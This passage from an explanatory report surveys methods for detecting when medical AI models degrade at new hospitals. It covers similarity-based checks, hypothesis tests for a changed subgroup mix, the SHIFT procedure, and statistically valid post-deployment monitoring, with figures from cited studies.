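4. The analyst scores the prediction model separately on similar and dissimilar patients.

Only the last step needs outcomes. The hospital also doesn't need the development data, which may be private, because the trained autoencoder is enough.

One study tested models that predict death within 30 days of catheter-based heart valve replacement, using data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. Each model was trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth. At all five, the model's Brier score was markedly worse for patients who were dissimilar to those in its training data.

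Part of that difference may come from the metric. As the skin lesion clusters in section 6 showed, the Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a score of 0.029 if 3% of patients die and 0.056 if 6% do, so a model would score worse on dissimilar patients if they were frailer. AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, also differed between the groups. But each hospital had only about 45 to 80 deaths in total, too few to measure AUROC precisely in both groups.

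Azizmalayeri and colleagues also weighted each hospital's patients to resemble the development patients. The model had done worse at four hospitals than in internal validation. Weighting shrank or removed the gap at three of them, which suggests that differences between the patients had caused it. The gap didn't shrink at the fourth, where mortality after weighting was 2.8%, against 3.4% in the development data. The researchers attribute this gap to a possible outcome shift, which weighting by inputs can't correct. But that hospital had only about 45 deaths, so the difference in mortality could easily be due to chance.

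The method could also produce a forecast, although the study did not test one. The Brier score is an average over patients, so the mix formula from section 2 applies to it. Another hospital could therefore count its dissimilar patients and estimate its overall score before knowing any outcomes. This estimate could be wrong because patients can be dissimilar in many ways, and the dissimilar patients at one hospital may have little in common with those at another.

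### Detecting a changed mix without diagnoses

Looking for unusual patients misses changes in how common the familiar types of patient are. In section 2's invented X-ray example, sensitivity for women fell because the new hospital X-rayed more of them at the bedside. The validation data already contained bedside images, so no single image would have looked unusual.

*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) compares three tests for a change in the mix of subgroups. In the most sensitive one, the analyst trains a network to tell validation images from the new hospital's images. If the two sets have the same mix, the network can't do better than chance on images it hasn't seen. The analyst compares the network's average output on unseen images from each set, then shuffles those images between the sets many times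 to see how large a difference chance would produce. The test doesn't need diagnoses or subgroup labels.

A test of the method used 130,576 retinal photographs and simulated a new hospital whose patients all came from one subgroup. The monitored model graded diabetic eye disease with an overall accuracy of 86.8%.

| Photographs at the new hospital | Change in the model's accuracy (points) | Chance of an alarm, 30 images | Chance of an alarm, 100 images |
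|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest of three quality grades | −2.3 | 73% | 100% |
| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataract | −2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Only women | +1.1 | 28% | 78% |
| Only one ethnic group | −5.8 to +3.2 | 91% on average | 99% on average |

The test detects a shift but does not show whether the shift is harmful. For example, it would usually raise an alarm at a clinic that saw only women, even though the model is slightly more accurate there than before. So Koch and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. A hospital that can work out which subgroup has grown can use the subgroup table and the mix formula to estimate the effect, as long as nothing has changed within the subgroups.

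Real changes are usually less extreme. The test still worked reliably when low-quality photographs were five times as likely to be sampled, but this raised their share from about 40% to 77%, still a large change. The sample sizes in the table also exclude the images used to train the network. When the network was trained on 1% of the original training images, the chance of detecting the quality shift from 100 test images fell to 72%.

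The model's confidence might help separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared an index of confidence with AUROC on 20 batches of tissue images from each of two new sources. AUROC fell where the index fell, and was stable or slightly better where the index held steady. But batches from one source have the same scanner and staining, so this is closer to two tests than to 40. Confidence also can't reveal an outcome shift, because the model is just as confident about the same image after doctors change the diagnostic rule.

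*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* proposes assigning each new patient to one of the clusters found during validation and alerting staff if the model was less accurate in that cluster. This applies the validation results to individual patients but doesn't check whether those results still hold.

### SHIFT: finding the subgroup and the cause

SHIFT, the test by Singh and colleagues, needs outcomes from both the validation data and the new hospital. The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering, such as 5% of patients, and a tolerance, such as a two-point loss of accuracy. The tolerance matters because staff learn to ignore alarms if they get them for trivial changes.

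The first stage tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than the tolerance. SHIFT does this separately for covariate shift and outcome shift, using the decomposition in section 2. Nobody can check every possible subgroup, so it searches for the most suspicious one:

1. The analyst splits the patients from each setting into two parts.
2. On one part, machine-learning models estimate how often the original model errs on each kind of patient in each setting. SHIFT uses these estimates to pick out a group that seems to have lost more than the tolerance.
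3. On the other part, SHIFT tests whether that group's loss really exceeds the tolerance.

Because step 3 uses fresh patients, regression to the mean does not exaggerate the result.

If the first stage finds a decline, the second looks for an explanation. For each variable or set of variables, SHIFT estimates what the losses would be if only that part of the data had shifted. It then tests whether any subgroup's actual decline exceeds this estimate by more than the tolerance. If the test finds no such subgroup, SHIFT flags the variable as a possible cause. With few patients, the test can't rule out enough variables, so SHIFT will tend to flag too many, and an expert has to check the list.

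In one simulation, Singh and colleagues changed the outcomes of 7.8% of patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.5%, a drop that would be easy to miss. With 2,000 patients from each setting, SHIFT detected the problem 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of distribution shift. When the inputs shifted instead, SHIFT detected the problem 94% of the time, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests.

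SHIFT was less successful at identifying who was affected, recovering the true subgroup with 74% accuracy for the outcome shift and 42% for the covariate shift. It was better at finding causes. In a simulation where two inputs shifted but only one mattered to the model, SHIFT flagged only that one, while three comparison methods flagged both.

SHIFT's main medical test, on the readmission model in section 2, used 7,468 patients with heart failure from one hospital and 6,515 from the other.

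The other main case study used census data rather than a medical AI system. A model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance lost 13.7% of its accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4% in a subgroup with half the people. SHIFT found that demographic variables could explain the decline. Singh and colleagues then compared three repairs, one of them based on the employment variables that a rival method had flagged:

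| Model | AUROC, everyone | AUROC, subgroup harmed by full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | Not reported |
| Retrained on all variables for everyone | 0.73 | 0.42 (0.25 to 0.59) |
| Updated on employment variables for everyone | 0.73 | Not reported |
| Adjusted by demographics, only in the subgroup SHIFT found | 0.75 | 0.66 (0.47 to 0.84) |

The targeted repair looks better, especially for people whom full retraining harmed, but the intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain.

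SHIFT needs a lot of labelled data. Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 people in the smallest subgroup. Each hospital therefore needs 2,000 patients with known outcomes if that subgroup is 5% of its patients, or 10,000 if it is 1%.

SHIFT's main limitation is in handling a new scanner. The covariate test works only if the validation data contain patients like all those at the new hospital, and the usual solution is to exclude anyone without a counterpart. If the new scanner's images look like nothing in the validation data, this excludes the patients the hospital is worried about. The outcome test has a similar problem, because it must extrapolate to estimate how often the model would have erred on such images before the shift. SHIFT also works best on tabular data. For images, an analyst can run the first stage on a network's features, but the second stage needs features that a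 person can name.

### Monitoring after release and the labels it requires

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals' checks of AI systems are mostly manual, occasional and based on average performance. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose monitoring with statistical tests that have stated error rates. Analysts would first test whether the data have shifted, then test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, and finally identify which subgroups are affected.

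Testing for a change in inputs doesn't require diagnoses, but testing for an outcome shift or a fall in performance does. If a hospital skips the outcome test to save work and checks performance only after the inputs have changed, it will miss an outcome shift that doesn't change the inputs.

The number of diagnoses a hospital needs depends on what it compares the new sensitivity with. Suppose sensitivity in a subgroup has fallen from 90% to 80%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Comparing the new sensitivity with a fixed minimum of 90% requires about 70 diseased patients. Comparing it with the sensitivity measured in the validation data requires about 155 from each period, because the earlier estimate is uncertain too.

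Even 70 patients with the disease is a lot for a small subgroup. If 10% of the subgroup has the disease, doctors have to verify the diagnoses of 700 members to find 70 cases, including members the model cleared. If the subgroup makes up 14% of patients, a hospital that sees 500 patients a month needs ten months to collect those 700.

Dolin and colleagues suggest reducing the work by verifying the most informative patients first, or by using substitutes such as billing codes. They acknowledge that substitutes add errors and can become less reliable over time. The Epic sepsis model, for example, looked much better when judged against billing codes than against clinical criteria. They also list finding the affected subgroups as an open problem.

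Testing every month multiplies false alarms, just as testing many subgroups does. At the usual 5% level, twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one, and with ten subgroups one is almost certain. Several methods from 2026 deal with this:

- *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size falls below a performance floor. The analyst can look at the results at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The test doesn't have to identify the worst subgroup.
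- *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) controls false alarms while tracking the average error since monitoring began. Such an average reacts slowly to late changes. If a model errs on 10% of patients for a year and then on 20% for three months, the average is only 12%.
- *KAISEN* (2026) monitors gaps in error rates between subgroups with CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It reports both the usual time between false alarms and the delay before a real change is noticed, but describes this as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

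*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) measures how much equally good models disagree about patients in a subgroup. This measure ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper recommends repeating the audit at each hospital. Although it measures disagreement rather than accuracy, the range is another sign that subgroup results vary between hospitals.

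### Which shifts each method would catch

None of these studies compared all the methods on the same shift, so the table is partly inference from how they work.

| Method | Needed from the new hospital | A covariate shift inside a reported subgroup | An outcome shift | An untested scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out hospitals or years | Nothing | Only if the existing data contain a similar shift | Only if the existing data contain a similar shift | No |
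| Similarity to development data | Inputs, plus outcomes to measure harm | Only if individual patients look unusual | No, unless outcomes are available | Probably, but the test did not use images |
| Test for a changed mix | Inputs | Yes, if run within the subgroup, but without showing harm | No | Probably, but without showing harm |
| SHIFT | Inputs and outcomes | Yes, with a possible cause | Yes, with a possible cause | Unreliable |
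| Monitoring each subgroup's score | Outcomes | Yes, but not the cause | Yes, but not the cause | Yes, after enough patients |

A simple method is enough to detect some failures. The weakest of the three tests by Koch and colleagues compares the model's earlier and later predictions, without training a new network on the hospital's images. It often missed changes in the mix of retinal photographs, but it would almost certainly have detected the software update in Scotland, after which Mia recalled about three times as many women. No test of inputs or predictions could detect a new diagnostic cut-off like the one for Disease X in section 1. Only new diagnoses, or someone who knew about the new rule, could reveal it.
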